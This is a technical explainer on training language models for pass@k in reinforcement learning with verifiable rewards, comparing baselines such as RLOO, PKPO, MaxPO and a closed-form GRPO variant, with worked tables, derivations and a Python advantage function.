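The ratio of binomials estimates the chance that k − 1 other attempts all fail, and it uses only the other n − 1 answers. This is the reweighting form with an unbiased weight, and *RSPO* arrives at the same formula by differentiating pass@k directly. The values for n = 8 and k = 4 are:

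| Correct answers c | Subset reward, correct | Subset reward, wrong | Leave-one-out, correct | Leave-one-out, wrong | Leave-one-out minus one, correct | Leave-one-out minus one, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.06 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.50 | – | −0.07 | – | 0 | – |

With leave-one-out minus one, the only correct answer in a group gets nearly nine times as much weight as each correct answer in a group with four. Under RLOO, it gets less than twice as much. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that the leave-one-out minus one weight is exactly 0 when a group has fewer than k − 1 wrong answers (here, six or more correct ones), because every subset of size k then contains at least two correct answers.

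These numbers already include a division by n, unlike the RLOO and GRPO advantages. Multiplying by n = 8 puts them on RLOO's scale, where a lone success gets 8 × 0.5 = 4, compared with +1 under RLOO. Training code that averages the gradient over the group would divide by n a second time and make the steps eight times smaller.

Walder and Karkhanis compared the variance of their estimators on a toy problem with k = 4, using 10,000 gradient estimates for each setting. The "leave-one-out minus one" estimator over all subsets had the lowest variance, but they still recommend trying both baselines.

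The preferred baseline has no effect when k = 1. A set of one answer has no other members to compare with, so each correct answer gets 1/n, each wrong one gets 0, and the method reduces to plain REINFORCE. The published code cannot run with k = 1 because it divides by k − 1. For their k = 1 runs, Walder and Karkhanis subtracted the mean reward of the other answers, as RLOO does, because training diverged without this baseline.

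### When k equals the group size

Tang and colleagues published the version with k = n, where the only subset is the whole group. Each answer's advantage is then the group's best reward minus the best reward without that answer. Only the best answer can have a nonzero advantage, which equals the gap between the best and second-best rewards. With 0/1 rewards, a single correct answer gets an advantage of 1. If two answers are correct, removing either one still leaves a correct answer, so every advantage is 0.

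The signal is therefore sparse. A group of eight answers contains exactly one success 39% of the time when p = 1/8, the most favourable value, but only 7% of the time when p = 0.01 and 3% when p = 0.5. With k = 4 and the same group size, leave-one-out minus one gives a nonzero update in 85% of groups at p = 0.5, though many of those updates are small. In Walder and Karkhanis's runs with 16 samples, targeting k = 8 led to a higher pass@16 than using Tang and colleagues' method with k = 16, probably because the k = 8 estimate was less noisy.

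Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the group's average advantage. A lone success among eight samples then gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. They call this variant biased because it maximizes the expected best of k − 1 samples instead of k. With a group of eight, it trains for pass@7 instead of pass@8, a minor drawback given that the advantages now sum to zero.

They tested both versions on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and k = 8. They used a simple policy gradient and PPO, and compared each version with ordinary training on the mean reward. The results on the test problems, in percent:

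| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, mean reward | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 |
| Policy gradient, pass@8 | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| Policy gradient, average subtracted | 19.3 | 39.5 | 51.9 |
| PPO, mean reward | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| PPO, pass@8 | 21.2 | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| PPO, average subtracted | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 |

Pass@k training raised scores by 10 to 15 points at 100 attempts and lowered them by 2 to 7 points at one attempt. The same pattern appeared under two different algorithms, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Scores rose more at 100 attempts than at 10, although training targeted only eight attempts. On the separate TACO programming problems, pass@k training again raised scores at 10 and 100 attempts, and the loss at one attempt was smaller.

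The mathematics results were weaker. Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with k = 4. On the training problems, pass@4 improved slightly more than it did under ordinary training, but ordinary training did about as well on the test problems. A 70-billion-parameter model showed no clear benefit. It already solved about 90% of the MATH training problems within four attempts, so groups with exactly one success were scarce. On HARP, a harder set of math problems, the 70B model showed a clear gain in pass@4, but again only on the training problems.

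These results also fit a more general difference between the methods. Sparse advantages move the model less per step, so pass@k training gets more improvement for a given distance from the starting model. Tang and colleagues note that ordinary training can still reach a given pass@k sooner because it moves the model faster.

### Graded rewards

Many checkers give partial credit, for example when a program passes 50% of its unit tests. The target is then max@k, the expected best reward among k samples, which equals pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1. The subset argument still works if each subset's score is the best reward in it instead of 1 or 0.

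Going through every subset would be slow, since 16 samples with k = 8 already give 12,870 of them. Walder and Karkhanis avoid this by sorting the rewards from lowest to highest, g₁ to gₙ. The sample in position i is the best member of exactly C(i − 1, k − 1) subsets, because its k − 1 companions must come from the i − 1 samples below it. The max@k estimate is therefore the sum of C(i − 1, k − 1) · gᵢ, divided by C(n, k). The reward of sample i counts the subsets where it is the best member, plus those where it accompanies a better sample j:

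If the n samples are sorted by increasing raw reward g, the pass@k reward for sample i is [C(i − 1, k − 1) · gᵢ + Σ C(j − 2, k − 2) · gⱼ] / C(n, k), where the sum runs over j > i.

Take four programs that pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of their tests, with k = 2. There are six pairs, and their best rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, so the max@2 estimate is 4.2/6, or 0.70. The weakest program belongs to the pairs that score 0.2, 0.5 and 1, so its subset reward is 1.7/6, or 0.28. Leave-one-out minus one subtracts its partner's reward in each pair, which leaves nothing:

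| Tests passed | Subset reward | Leave-one-out minus one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.28 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The two weakest programs get the same subset reward because, when they are paired with each other, both receive the better one's score. Their rewards differ once the baseline is applied. Small examples like this are also useful for testing code, since Walder and Karkhanis thank a reader for correcting errors in three of their equations for graded rewards.

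With graded rewards, raising k also favors riskier answers. In Walder and Karkhanis's toy problem, the policy picks a number near an adjustable mean, and the reward is the square of that number up to 1 and zero above 1. As k grows, the best mean moves closer to 1. More samples then exceed 1 and get zero reward, but the best of the k samples is more likely to land just below 1.

### The June 2026 correction

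In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) argue that both PKPO baselines are the wrong size on average. Their main criticism is that leave-one-out minus one never gives negative advantages, so the advantages average above zero and are in this sense overestimated. The expected gradient is still correct. But because the baseline is too low, updates raise the probability of whatever the model happened to sample, which adds noise and, they warn, may steer training toward poor choices. The divergence that Walder and Karkhanis saw at k = 1 without mean subtraction is consistent with this concern.

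Plain leave-one-out errs in the other direction. When all eight answers are correct, the reward is k/n, or 4/8, but the baseline is k/(n − 1), or 4/7. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of −0.07, as in the last row of the baseline table. The update then makes all eight answers less likely.

The obvious repair is to take the leave-one-out-minus-one advantages and subtract from each one the average of the others. That would bias the gradient, because answer i is one of the answers that the others have to beat, so it affects their advantages. Takashiro and colleagues instead recompute the advantage of each other answer j with answer i removed from the comparison, and subtract the average of those values. They call this baseline leave-two-out because the companions of j then exclude both i and j. The full method, MaxPO, simplifies to

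(k/n) × (average best reward of subsets that contain i − average best reward of subsets that do not).

For n = 8 and k = 4, correct answers get advantages of 0.50, 0.21 and 0.01 when c is 1, 2 and 4, and wrong answers get −0.07, −0.07 and −0.01. The advantages sum to zero in every group. In the four-program example, they are −0.13, −0.13, −0.03 and +0.30. The program that passes half its tests beats the average of the other three but still gets a negative advantage, because pairs that include it average 0.67 and pairs without it average 0.73.

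The method needs k to be at most n − 1, since some subsets must exclude answer i. When k = n − 1, it is identical to the variant that Tang and colleagues described as biased, so their rule for groups of eight was already an unbiased, zero-sum estimator for pass@7. Takashiro and colleagues also show that the pass@k formula Zhipeng Chen and others published in August 2025 gives the same advantages, apart from a constant and a division by the standard deviation.

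How much this correction reduces noise should depend on the number of successes. The sum of squared advantages in a group gives a rough measure of the noise if the answers' gradients are equally large and unrelated. For n = 8 and k = 4, switching from leave-one-out minus one to leave-two-out changes this sum from 0.25 to 0.29 with one success, from 0.16 to 0.12 with two, and from 0.013 to 0.002 with four. By this measure, the correction helps on problems the model often solves but not on those with a single success, where pass@k training could help most. The real benefit may be larger, because zero-sum advantages also cancel any component that the answers' gradients share, which this measure ignores.

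Takashiro and colleagues trained two models with groups of eight and k = 2, then drew 1,024 answers per problem on five math benchmarks. The averages, in percent:

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 40.7 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| | PKPO | 37.2 | 51.4 | 70.6 |
| | MaxPO | 39.9 | 56.2 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.4 | 38.2 | 62.1 |
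| | PKPO | 20.1 | 37.1 | 63.5 |
| | MaxPO | 21.8 | 38.7 | 65.0 |

MaxPO beat PKPO at every number of attempts on both models and nearly matched GRPO at one attempt. Takashiro and colleagues report gains over PKPO of 5.2% and 2.4% at 256 attempts. These are relative gains; the absolute differences are 3.7 and 1.5 points. Over three seeds on the Llama model, MaxPO's gradient variance at the end of training, estimated from the optimizer's running averages, was 77% lower than PKPO's. This supports their explanation, but the main comparison uses only k = 2. In their small simulated problems, the noise reduction was largest when k was moderate relative to the group size and shrank as k approached it, so these results are weaker evidence for targets such as pass@7 with groups of eight.

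## Computing pass@k advantages inside GRPO

Most RLVR code already runs GRPO. It can train for pass@k without a new choice of baseline by treating each subset of k answers as one answer and applying GRPO's formula to the subsets. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) at Renmin University of China and ByteDance Seed present three versions of this method. Only the last is worth using, but its formula is easier to follow after the first two.

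### Three ways to form the subsets

Full sampling splits the n answers into separate subsets of k and discards any left over. A subset's reward is 1 if at least one of its answers is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO's formula turns these rewards into advantages, and every answer receives the advantage of its subset.

With n = 8 and k = 4, the group splits into only two subsets. If one answer is correct, its subset gets +1 and the other gets −1, so the update reinforces the correct answer along with the three wrong ones randomly placed in its subset. If two answers are correct, they fall into different subsets with probability 4/7. Both subsets then succeed and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, even though putting both correct answers in the same subset would have produced a training signal.

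More subsets would help, but under full sampling each one needs k new answers. For example, 32 subsets of four require 128 answers per problem, and generating answers takes much of the computing time in this kind of training.

Bootstrap sampling picks k different answers at random from the n, scores them as a subset, puts them back and repeats. An answer can appear in several subsets, and its advantage is the sum of those subsets' advantages. Chen, Qin and colleagues draw as many subsets as there are answers, so 32 answers give 32 subsets.

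They compared full sampling with bootstrap sampling by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve mazes drawn in text characters, where the model must list the moves from start to exit. With 32 answers per problem, bootstrap sampling beat full sampling. It also reached pass@k and pass@1 similar to those of full sampling with 128 answers, four times as many. The evidence is training curves on one maze size, so it supports only a rough comparison.

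With 32 answers, bootstrap sampling draws only 32 of the 35,960 possible subsets of four, so its results still depend on chance. The third version, which the paper calls analytical derivation, uses a formula to average over all the subsets. It needs no more answers than ordinary GRPO and no random draws once the answers have been generated.

The three versions remove different amounts of noise, as in a group of eight answers where only one is correct. Full sampling with k = 4 always gives three of the seven wrong answers a positive advantage. Under bootstrap sampling with eight draws, each wrong answer has about a 30% chance of getting one. The formula gives every wrong answer the same small negative advantage. None of the three versions removes the larger source of noise, which is the model's random sampling of the eight answers.

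To test whether the accidental credit for wrong answers usefully encourages exploration, Chen, Qin and colleagues flipped the rewards of 10%, 30% and 50% of the wrong answers during training. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse as the share rose. Flipping rewards adds a cruder kind of noise than the subsets do, but the result gives no reason to keep the credit that the formula removes.

The maze scores by version, averaged over eight maze sizes and in percent:

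| Training | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (pass@1) | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| Full sampling | 12.7 | 24.7 |
| Bootstrap sampling | 16.8 | 26.7 |
| Formula | 47.7 | 65.0 |

The formula's lead looks too large to come from noise reduction alone. Chen, Qin and colleagues describe a turning point in maze training after which the reward climbs, so a run that reaches it slightly earlier can finish far ahead. Without repeated runs, the results are better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the gap.

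### Deriving the closed form

The formula takes five short steps. The mean subset reward is the estimator that evaluators use for pass@k:

R = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Subset rewards are 0 or 1, so squaring them changes nothing and their variance is R − R². The standard deviation is

σ = √(R(1 − R)).

(The paper's general definition of the standard deviation puts the division by n outside the square root, apparently by mistake. Code that copies it would inflate every advantage. The closed form uses the usual definition.)

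GRPO's rule then gives a successful subset the advantage (1 − R)/σ and a failed one −R/σ. The two differ by exactly 1/σ.

Each answer takes the average advantage of the C(n − 1, k − 1) subsets that contain it. For a correct answer, all of those subsets succeed, so

A_correct = (1 − R)/σ = √((1 − R)/R).

A wrong answer's subset fails only when its other k − 1 members come from the remaining n − c − 1 wrong answers. The share of its subsets that fail is

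F = C(n − c − 1, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1),

and each failed subset costs it 1/σ relative to a successful one. Its average is therefore

A_wrong = (1 − R − F)/σ.

This last expression hides a simpler one. Because C(a, k) equals (a/k) · C(a − 1, k − 1), F equals (1 − R) · n/(n − c), and substituting that gives

A_wrong = −A_correct · c/(n − c).

The advantages in a group thus sum to zero, as in GRPO. Setting k = 1 makes R equal to c/n and returns the ordinary GRPO advantages. Thrampoulidis and colleagues use this simplification to show that the whole method multiplies each GRPO advantage by one number,

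√((1 − R)/R) · √(c/(n − c)),

which is the same for correct and wrong answers in a group.

For n = 8, k = 4 and c = 2, R is 0.786 and σ is 0.410. A correct answer gets 0.214/0.410, or +0.52. Ten of a wrong answer's 35 subsets fail, so F is 0.286 and the wrong answer gets (0.214 − 0.286)/0.410, or −0.17. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Correct answers c (of n = 8) | R | σ | Correct | Wrong | Multiple of GRPO |
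|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −0.14 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.410 | +0.52 | −0.17 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.929 | 0.258 | +0.28 | −0.17 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.119 | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every multiple in the last column is below 1, so at the same learning rate this formula makes smaller updates than standard GRPO, even on hard problems. The advantage of a lone success falls from +2.65 to +1.00, and when a group has four successes, the advantage of each falls from +1.00 to +0.12. Hard problems gain weight only relative to easier ones. Anyone who swaps the formula into a working GRPO setup will probably see slower progress until they raise the learning rate.

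The same caution applies when switching from bootstrap sampling to the formula. Bootstrap sampling adds up an answer's subset advantages, while the formula averages them. With n draws of size k, each answer appears in k subsets on average, so the bootstrap advantages are about k times as large.

With five or more correct answers, at most three are wrong, so every subset of four succeeds and the group produces no update. This happens in 36% of groups when p = 0.5 and in more than 99% when p = 0.9. Under ordinary GRPO, fewer than 1% of groups produce no update at p = 0.5, and 43% at p = 0.9. The pass@k formula's lack of updates on easy problems is intended, since pass@4 is already near its maximum. When all eight answers are wrong (c = 0), neither method produces an update.

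At these settings, these advantages differ from MaxPO's only in the division by σ, which partly works against the purpose of the method. For a lone success σ is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantage. With four successes σ is only 0.119, so the division makes the advantage more than eight times as large. As a result, a lone success gets about eight times the advantage of a success in a group with four, compared with 35 times under MaxPO. The division also means that training no longer follows the gradient of pass@k exactly, although Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that for large n it follows the gradient of a surrogate reward that rises whenever pass@k does.

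### Replacing the advantage line

In a GRPO implementation, only the step from rewards to advantages has to change. For one group of 0/1 rewards:

```python
from math import comb, sqrt

def passk_advantages(rewards, k):
    n = len(rewards)
    c = sum(r == 1 for r in rewards)
    if not 1 <= k <= n:
        raise ValueError("k must be between 1 and n")

    # Zero variance: all subsets fail, or all succeed.
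    if c == 0 or n - c < k:
        return [0.0] * n

    fail = comb(n - c, k) / comb(n, k)      # 1 - R
    correct = sqrt(fail / (1 - fail))
    wrong = -correct * c / (n - c)
    return [correct if r == 1 else wrong for r in rewards]
```

Besides avoiding 0/0, the early return prevents an error in the wrong-answer formula when a group has no wrong answers. In that case, the paper's version of the formula has a binomial coefficient with n − c − 1 = −1 on top, which makes Python's `comb` raise an error, and the simplified version divides by zero. Adding a small constant to σ, the usual GRPO safeguard, would fix neither problem.

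verl, an open-source training library whose code carries ByteDance's copyright, computes GRPO advantages in a loop over the batch. It subtracts the group mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation plus 10⁻⁶. The function above replaces that line and should run once per group, after the code has collected the scores that belong to the same problem. The result then applies to every token of the answer as before.

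This library already includes an option called `grpo_passk`, but it implements Tang and colleagues' rule, not the method described here. That rule sets k equal to the group size, and the option has no separate setting for k. By default, the code also divides the rule's advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a lone success among eight gets +2.83. With two successes, every advantage is 0, whereas the formula described here still gives each success +0.52 for k = 4.

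The library also sums all token-level rewards into one score. If that score includes a format bonus or a length penalty as well as correctness, a correct answer can score something other than 1, so the code should count c from the checker's verdicts instead. Graded rewards need a max@k method such as PKPO or MaxPO, because the closed form counts only successes and failures.

A quick test is to compare the output with the table above, then set k = 1 and compare the output with ordinary GRPO. For n = 8, this library's GRPO advantages will be about 6% smaller because it divides by n − 1 instead of n when computing the standard deviation.

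### Why the formula needs a trustworthy checker

The formula gives its largest advantages to groups with few successes, so it relies heavily on those few answers actually being correct. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) tried the formula without an answer key. They sampled several answers to each problem from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and treated the most common answer as correct. Ordinary training on these labels made pass@k collapse. The pass@k formula recovered only part of the drop, and pass@k still declined as training went on.

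Li and colleagues blame wrong labels on the problems where the model's answers agree least. With eight samples and k = 4, if the most common answer appears only twice, it is quite likely wrong, but the formula gives each copy an advantage of +0.52. If it appears six times, it is much more likely right, but its advantage is zero. Training therefore reinforces the least reliable labels most strongly. To fix this, they have the model check the candidate answers to a low-agreement problem before training on it, and they skip the problem if no candidate passes.

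An unreliable checker could cause similar trouble in ordinary RLVR. If a wrong program passes weak tests on a hard problem, it is likely to be the only "success" in its group, and a success has the greatest relative weight when it is the only one.

### Total advantage per problem

To explain why their method works, Chen, Qin and colleagues add up the sizes of all the advantages in a group, ignoring signs:

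η = c · |A_correct| + (n − c) · |A_wrong|.

A problem with a large η has a large influence on the update. Since the advantages sum to zero, the correct and wrong answers each contribute half of η, so η = 2c · A_correct. Under GRPO this equals 2√(c(n − c)), which is largest when half of the answers are correct.

For n = 32, they put the pass@8 peak at 25% accuracy, or eight correct answers. Their own formula gives a different result. With k = 8 and c = 8, the share of subsets that fail is C(24, 8)/C(32, 8), or 0.070. A correct answer gets √(0.070/0.930), or 0.274, and η is 16 × 0.274 = 4.39. With c = 4, the share that fails is C(28, 8)/C(32, 8), or 0.295, a correct answer gets 0.648, and η is 8 × 0.648 = 5.18. More of the curve:

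| Correct answers c (of n = 32) | η, GRPO | η, k = 4 | η, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.14 | 5.29 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 15.49 | 7.16 | 4.48 |
| 4 | 21.17 | 9.20 | 5.18 |
| 5 | 23.24 | 9.76 | 5.17 |
| 8 | 27.71 | 10.36 | 4.39 |
| 12 | 30.98 | 9.47 | 2.64 |
| 16 | 32.00 | 7.39 | 1.12 |
| 24 | 27.71 | 2.12 | 0.01 |

For k = 8, the peak is at four correct answers, and five give almost the same value, so the peak lies at 12.5% to 16% accuracy. The 25% figure is right for k = 4, where eight correct answers give 10.36, just above 10.31 for seven and 10.29 for nine. The 25% figure may come from plotting or reading off the curve for the wrong k.

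The direction of the claim still holds, and the corrected numbers strengthen it. With GRPO, total advantage peaks on problems the model solves half the time. Pass@8 training moves that peak to problems the model solves about one time in seven, and for k = 16 it moves down to two correct answers out of 32.

The drop in η past its peak may matter more than the peak itself. GRPO's η is symmetric, so a problem with 24 correct answers counts as much as one with eight. Under the pass@k formula with k = 8, the problem with 24 counts for almost nothing. Chen, Qin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the peak and the drop by training with two intermediate rules alongside GRPO and the pass@k formula. One set the advantages of easy problems to zero, and the other blended GRPO's advantages with the pass@k ones.

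Setting the easy problems' advantages to zero raised the training reward and test scores above those of ordinary training, but it delayed the plateau rather than preventing it. Models trained with the two rules that shrink advantages gradually as accuracy rises kept improving. Moving the peak towards harder problems made the turning point in the reward come earlier. Chen, Qin and colleagues conclude that the gradual decline keeps training from stalling and that the position of the peak determines its speed. They call this conclusion preliminary, which seems right, because their rules differ in more than one feature at a time.

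They then moved the peak of η as far as it can go, to groups with a single success in 32, by multiplying every advantage by 4/(10 log(c + 0.5)). If log is the natural logarithm, this factor is 0.99 for one correct answer, 0.44 for two and 0.27 for four. Pass@k rose faster early in training, but pass@1 improved more slowly.

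## How the formulas redistribute effort between easy and hard problems

With 0/1 rewards, RLOO, GRPO and the pass@k rules each give one advantage to every correct answer in a group and another to every wrong answer. Both values depend only on c, so the rules can be compared using these two values alone. Thrampoulidis and colleagues use this to put the rules in a common framework and derive each rule's surrogate reward, the function of p it effectively maximizes.

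### Two weights for each group

Let G₊ be the average of ∇ log π(y) over the correct answers in a group, and G₋ the average over the wrong ones. The update from the group is then

w₊ G₊ − w₋ G₋,

where w₊ is the share of correct answers times their advantage, and w₋ is the share of wrong answers times the size of theirs. Write x for c/n and, as before, R for the group's pass@k estimate. The weights, leaving out constant factors, are:

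| Rule | Weight on correct, w₊ | Weight on wrong, w₋ | Surrogate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | x(1 − x) | x(1 − x) | p |
| GRPO | √(x(1 − x)) | √(x(1 − x)) | 2·arcsin(√p) |
| Chen, Qin and colleagues | x√((1 − R)/R) | x√((1 − R)/R) | (2/k)·arcsin(√pass@k) |
| Pass@k RLOO | f₊ · x(1 − x) | f₋ · x(1 − x) | pass@k |

The advantages of the first three rules sum to zero in every group, so their weights are symmetric. Each rule shifts probability from the sampled wrong answers to the sampled correct ones, and the rules differ only in how strongly they do so for a given c. The advantages of Chen, Qin and colleagues therefore equal GRPO's times a common factor.

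The last rule comes from differentiating pass@k directly. Thrampoulidis and colleagues multiply each RLOO advantage by an estimate of the chance that k − 1 other attempts all fail. To avoid bias, the estimate excludes the answer being weighted, so correct and wrong answers get different factors, f₊ and f₋. With n = 8 attempts, k = 4 and c = 2 correct answers, a correct answer has six wrong answers among the other seven, so f₊ = C(6, 3)/C(7, 3) = 0.57. A wrong answer has five, so f₋ = C(5, 3)/C(7, 3) = 0.29. The RLOO advantages of +0.86 for correct answers and −0.29 for wrong ones become +0.49 and −0.08.

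These advantages no longer sum to zero. In total, the two correct answers gain 0.98 and the six wrong ones lose 0.49, which leaves a net push towards whatever the model sampled. An unbiased pass@k gradient does not require this asymmetry, since MaxPO is also unbiased and its advantages sum to zero.

### From weights to surrogate rewards

Suppose the group is so large that c/n is practically equal to p. G₊ is then close to ∇p/p, because ∇p is an average to which only the correct answers contribute, and they make up a share p of all answers. G₋ is close to −∇p/(1 − p), because the gradients of all answers together average to zero. Substituting both into the update gives

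[w₊/p + w₋/(1 − p)] ∇p.

The expression in brackets is the slope of the surrogate reward S(p). For RLOO, it is (1 − p) + p = 1, so S is p itself. For GRPO, it is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of 2·arcsin(√p). For the rule of Chen, Qin and colleagues, it is √((1 − pass@k)/pass@k)/(1 − p), which is the slope of (2/k)·arcsin(√pass@k) by the chain rule, since (1 − p)^(k−1) equals (1 − pass@k)/(1 − p).

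Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, independently derived the arcsine surrogate for GRPO. They also found that a simpler method, which averages the gradients of the correct answers and ignores the wrong ones, has a surrogate close to log p. Statisticians have long used the arcsine of a square root to make the noise in an observed success rate roughly independent of the true rate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues suspect a link to stable training but don't establish one, and Davis and Recht say they are not sure why this would be a good scaling.

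The slopes show how each rule divides its effort. For k = 8:

| Success probability p | RLOO | GRPO | Exact pass@8, k(1 − p)^(k−1) | Chen, Qin and colleagues, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.0000008 | 0.001 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate can absorb any constant multiplier. Exact pass@8 gives a problem with p = 0.01 about 120 times the factor of one with p = 0.5. The same ratio is 28 for the formula from Chen, Qin and colleagues and 5 for GRPO. GRPO also raises the factor for nearly solved problems, so p = 0.9 gets as much as p = 0.1, but neither pass@k rule does this. Without rescaling, the pass@8 factor is larger than RLOO's below p = 0.26 and smaller above it.

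The factor multiplies ∇p, which is usually small when p is small, so the hardest problems can have a large factor without dominating training. In the simplest case, a single adjustable number sets a problem's log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), which makes ∇p equal to p(1 − p). The pass@8 gradient is then 8p(1 − p)^8, which is 0.07 at p = 0.01, 0.34 at p = 0.1 and 0.016 at p = 0.5. It peaks at p = 1/(k + 1), or about 11% for k = 8, so pass@8 training concentrates on problems that the model solves about one time in nine and puts much less effort into those it almost never solves.

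### From a chosen function to advantages

The same steps work in reverse. Choose a function S(p), take its slope S′, and give each answer the advantage

S′(c/n) × (reward − c/n).

In existing GRPO code, this means multiplying each advantage by S′(x)√(x(1 − x)) before the clip.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes the target S(p) = log p because it matches the log-likelihood used in supervised training. The slope is 1/p, so a correct answer gets an advantage of (n − c)/c and a wrong one gets −1. With eight answers, the correct ones get +7 when c = 1, +3 when c = 2, +1 when c = 4 and +0.14 when c = 7. The gradient of log p is the sum of all the pass@k gradients, each divided by its k, so training on log p targets every number of attempts, with the most weight on a single attempt. Unlike pass@8 training, it continues to improve performance on easy problems, because the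 slope never falls below 1.

Some rules that began as practical adjustments also have simple surrogates. F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(1 − c/n), which changes the slope to 1/√p and the surrogate to 2√p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues multiply by 1 − c/n instead and call the rule Skew-R. Its surrogate is arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). The second term is largest at p = 0.5, so they interpret it as a regularizer, a penalty against fitting the training problems too closely. They note that the developers of the Kimi 1.5 model sought a similar effect by sampling training problems in proportion to 1 − c/n.

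Thrampoulidis and colleagues tested Skew-R by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH problems for 40 steps, using groups of eight responses. Averaged over three exams, pass@1 was 21.3% with GRPO and 20.5% with Skew-R, while pass@256 was 72.5% with GRPO and 74.4% with Skew-R. The three exams have 100 problems in total. Within 256 attempts, the GRPO model solved 75 of them and the Skew-R model solved 77. That difference could easily be chance, and the researchers describe the experiments as preliminary.

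### What changes with eight samples

A surrogate reward describes the limit of very large groups, but groups of eight are common. Davis and Recht give an exact formula for any n. Take one answer and let s be the number of correct answers among the other n − 1. Find the gap between the advantage this answer would get if it were correct and the advantage it would get if it were wrong, then average that gap over s. The result is the factor that actually multiplies ∇p. For GRPO and the rule of Chen, Qin and colleagues with k = 4, this gives:

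| p | GRPO, large n | GRPO, n = 8 | Chen, Qin and colleagues, large n | Chen, Qin and colleagues, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

With eight samples, GRPO is much closer to RLOO than the arcsine suggests. A problem with p = 0.01 gets 1.4 times the factor of one with p = 0.5, instead of 5 times. This is because the smallest nonzero success rate in a group of eight is 1/8, so a lone success gets the same advantage whether p is 0.1 or 0.001. The pass@4 rule also favours hard problems less than its surrogate implies, with a ratio of 4.3 instead of 9.7 between the factors at the same two success rates. It reduces the factor on easy problems more sharply than the surrogate does, because groups with five or more correct answers produce no update.

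*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) states that if an answer's advantage depends only on its correctness and c, the average factor is a polynomial in p of degree at most n − 1. The factor therefore stays bounded as p approaches 0, while 1/p grows without bound. When the objective is log p, the intended factor is 1/p, which is 100 at p = 0.01. With n = 8 and code that skips groups with no correct answer, the actual factor is 6.8, and training optimizes the sum of pass@j/j for j from 1 to 7 instead of log p. Exact pass@k estimators give the intended average factor as long as n is at least k.

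Different rules can also look identical in the large-n limit. Mahdavi and colleagues weighted advantages by (1 − c/n)^(k−1), which is biased but has the same large-n target as the unbiased weights. Its practical advantages are that it still works when k exceeds n and that it shrinks gradually where the unbiased weight drops to exactly zero. With n = 8, k = 4 and six correct answers, for example, it is 0.016 instead of 0.

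Thrampoulidis and colleagues compared the two kinds of weight on GRPO advantages by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems of the form a × b + c × d. With groups of eight and a target of k = 2, the unbiased weights did better for most numbers of attempts. With k = 3, the biased weights did better with four or more attempts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues suggest that the unbiased weights may have been noisier or may have cut off the easier problems too early. All of these calculations assume one update per batch of samples. With several updates, the clip becomes active and the surrogate is only approximate.

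### Whether pass@k pays for different solutions

With independent samples, pass@k on a single problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one sample is correct. This rises with p all the way to p = 1, and a model that prints the same correct solution every time scores 100% on both pass@1 and pass@k. For a single problem, the formula therefore does not support the common claim, made by Chen, Qin and colleagues, that a "smart" policy will maximize pass@k by generating k different solutions that cover different parts of the solution space.

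The formulas also don't reward variety among correct solutions when p is below 1. One model might produce a single correct solution with probability 0.5, and another might produce five different correct solutions with probability 0.1 each. Both have p = 0.5 and a pass@4 of 94%. If a group contains two correct answers, each gets the same advantage whether they use the same method or unrelated ones, because the formulas use only c, the number of correct answers. Variety among wrong answers doesn't affect the score either.

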